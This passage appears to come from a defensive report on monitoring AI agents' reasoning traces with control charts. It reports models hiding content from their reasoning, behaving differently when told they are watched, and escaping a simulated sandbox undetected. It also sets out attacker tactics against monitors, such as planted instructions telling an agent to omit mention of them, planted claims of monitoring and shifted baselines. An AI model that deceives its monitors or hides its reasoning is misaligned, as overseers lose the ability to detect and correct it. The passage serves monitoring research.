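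These rates are for whole traces, which can make control look weaker than it is. Suppose a model obeys the lowercase rule in 95% of its sentences, independently of one another, and a single capital letter makes the whole trace fail. Only 13% of its 40-sentence traces would comply, and 2% of its 80-sentence traces. This could explain part of OpenAI's finding that control falls as models reason for longer. An attacker trying to evade a chart doesn't need perfect compliance, because a CUSUM or an average responds to the total deviation.

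The test's instructions are also only a proxy for what an attacker would want. Writing in lowercase doesn't hide anything from a monitor that reads for meaning, and it is a different task from keeping surprisal or sentence length close to a baseline. The instruction to avoid keywords is closer. OpenAI itself warns that the test may overestimate or underestimate how well models control their reasoning, because it covers a narrow set of instructions and models control some features of their traces better than others.

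*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report published on 2 December, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still had difficulty keeping this up in traces of tens of thousands of words.

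AISI limits that finding to tests in which the model received an explicit instruction, and gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. That limit is important for the risk that a model hides its reasoning on its own initiative, but it matters much less for prompt injection, because the attacker can write the instruction. For example, an attacker can plant a message that tells the agent to make a payment and not to mention the message in its reasoning.

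### Models that know someone is watching

An operator may want to keep a monitor secret because models sometimes behave differently when they know about it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them they were being monitored. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

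An attacker could easily exploit this by planting a claim that someone is monitoring the agent's reasoning, which might shorten the trace and leave a chart with fewer steps to add up. A lower limit on trace length may not detect the change. The earlier baseline for lookup questions had a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, so its lower three-sigma limit is 50 tokens. A trace cut to half the usual length, or 250 tokens, would be well above that limit.

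Monitoring agents' actions alone would not easily replace monitoring their reasoning. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These percentages exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

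### Solving problems without writing them out

Researchers measure how well a model reasons without written steps by making it answer immediately. They express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes correctly half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and found that the horizon was roughly three minutes for models like GPT-5.5 and had doubled about every year since 2019.

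GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was far ahead of that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between eight minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from three minutes to 15 would have taken 2.3 years, and going from three to 40 would have taken 3.7. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is imprecise because the model solved almost all of the test problems, so few were hard enough to show its limit.

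AISI found a similar result in mathematics. Without writing out any working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before solved only problems that would take such a student six minutes or less.

These horizons measure what a model can do, and a model that can skip the written steps may still write them. Dhoot found that models often disclosed a hint even when they could decode it internally. But the horizons weaken the argument that models must write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. If an attack requires a calculation that takes a person ten minutes, GPT-5.5 would probably have to write it down, while Astra might not. The 50% mark also understates the risk from an attacker who can try many times and needs the model to succeed only once.

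If newer models can reason without writing out their steps, this would most help attacks that need planning and do their harm through an action. It would make little difference to an attack that replaces an account number, which never needed written steps, or to OverThink, which fails without them.

#### The dispute over architecture

Some of Astra's improvement may come from its design. A looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can carry out a longer chain of calculation without writing anything. Reports in the news that Astra uses this design led to a public argument about whether OpenAI had given up readable reasoning for better performance. People on both sides had co-written the 2025 position paper on monitorability (TNW, 2026).

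Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping is the cause. A Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, gives the alternative explanation that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less written reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

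Both explanations could be partly right. Fewer mistakes would shorten traces, but would not alone explain how a model solves hard problems with no trace. Outsiders can't settle the question without more information from developers. Redwood Research (2026) has proposed that companies regularly publish externally verified information on how much reasoning their architectures allow outside the text.

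### What training changes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined what affects two proxies for monitorability, a model's ability without written steps and its control over its reasoning trace. Ability without written steps was higher when the base model, before any reasoning training, predicted text better (had lower perplexity). Some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the trace. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but calls both measures imperfect proxies.

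The link to perplexity is the most worrying, because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with lower monitorability, and argues that every frontier developer should publish how the two are related in its own models.

The findings on reinforcement learning seem to conflict. In March, OpenAI reported that a seven-billion-parameter model's control over its reasoning trace fell more than tenfold as it trained on mathematics. In November, it reported that reinforcement learning can increase this control. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. Practice at following complicated instructions could plausibly help a model follow instructions about its trace, while practice at mathematics would not.

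The direct tests from 2025 were also more encouraging than the proxies. Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. But developers have since found a decline in their own assessments too. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported a significant drop in monitorability for Astra, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions.

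#### Grading the trace or the answer

Korbak and colleagues also warn that grading a model's reasoning during training, to make it shorter or keep it to a certain style, might make the trace a less accurate record of how the model reaches its decisions. For instance, a model penalised for mentioning a shortcut could learn to take the shortcut but leave it out of the trace.

In a hypothetical example, a model takes 100 shortcuts before such training and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. After training, it takes 60 and mentions 39. Counting only the mentioned shortcuts would suggest a large improvement, but the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have more than doubled, from 10 to 21. If a monitor caught exactly the shortcuts mentioned in the trace, its detection rate would fall from 90% to 65%. OpenAI has committed to not putting direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier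 models.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training can make reasoning traces less revealing even when only the output is graded. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. A safe-looking trace also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the trace that led to it. The researchers tested a remedy for each problem, and the two together gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

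### Training traces to be more informative

If training can make a trace less informative, it may also be able to make one more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its output. The reward needs no labelled examples. It also needs no monitor, which avoids the known danger that a model trained against a monitor may learn to fool it.

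The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. For a given prompt x, the mutual information between the trace z and the output y is

I = average of log [ p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) ]

Suppose that, before it starts reasoning, an agent is equally likely to pay either of two accounts, and that its trace always makes clear which one it will pay. Reading the trace raises the probability assigned to the correct account from 1/2 to 1, so I = log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the trace is equally compatible with both accounts, I is zero.

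Bakker and Anwar first tested the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable for different reasons. Training had compressed the reasoning in one, training against a monitor had taught another to obscure its reasoning, and the third had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, training with the method made it easier for monitors and hidden-state probes to predict unsafe responses, and the final answer came to depend more on the trace.

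These results are promising, particularly for the model that had learned to obscure its reasoning. But an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), showed that a monitor needs the trace and the output to share information, and that this alone isn't enough. The monitor may be unable to extract the information, for example because the wording is too obscure.

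The method also has a weakness against steering. A trace can predict a payment perfectly by naming the account, without revealing that the account number came from a planted instruction. And if an injection determines the outcome as soon as the agent reads it, p(y | x) is already close to 1, so the formula gives almost zero whatever the trace contains. Jia and colleagues found that reading the injection often determined most of the outcome. Training on other prompts might still teach the model to reason openly in such cases, but this would need to be tested separately.

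Operators who can't retrain a model can instead ask it a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint. OpenAI found that this improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning that the model wrote before replying to the follow-up, so customers who see only replies would gain less.

### What a new model does to a control chart

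Even a harmless change in how a model reasons can make a control chart unreliable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and linked gains in monitorability to lower entropy in the responses, as the model's reasoning became narrower and more predictable. This helps a monitor that reads for meaning, but an entropy chart calibrated on the older model would have its centre line too high.

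Suppose the entropy of each step averages half a standard deviation lower in the new model than in the old one, with the same spread. The next table shows how this affects the CUSUM from the 12-step example (k = 0.5, h = 5) when the operator keeps the old baseline. The attack raises every score in the second half of a 40-step trace by one standard deviation.

| Model | Normal traces flagged | Steered traces detected |
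|---|---|---|
| Old model | About 4% | More than 90% |
| New model, entropy half a sigma lower | About 0.04% | Roughly a third |

The operator would see far fewer false alarms and might take this for an improvement. A shift in the other direction would be much easier to notice, because if entropy averaged half a standard deviation higher, the chart would flag about two-thirds of normal traces.

Length can change just as much. In Raschka's example, which compares two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance. A switch to a model that much wordier would raise the lookup baseline's average from 500 to 900 tokens. If the standard deviation grew in proportion, more than 40% of normal traces would exceed the old limit of 950.

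Switching the other way, from the wordy model to the concise one, would leave the limit too high. A baseline from the wordy model would have a mean of 900 tokens, a standard deviation of 270 and an upper limit of 1,710. The concise model's traces would average 500 tokens, so an attacker could add about 1,200 tokens to a typical trace without triggering an alarm, compared with 450 under the correct limit.

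Recalibrating after the update corrects these errors, but it doesn't help if the new model has stopped writing the evidence in its reasoning. Before switching, the operator should run the same test attacks and their clean twins on both models and recompute the ratio R for every signal. A signal whose R has fallen sharply will detect little, even with a perfect new baseline.

The attacks should include some that exploit the weaknesses described above. One version could include an instruction not to mention the planted text, and another could include a claim that someone is monitoring the agent's reasoning. The operator should also repeat the comparison with reasoning switched off, where the provider allows it.

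A small test is enough to detect a large decline. If reasoning traces mentioned 90% of successful attacks on the older model but only 65% on the newer one, about 40 successful attacks on each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take nearly 700 on each.
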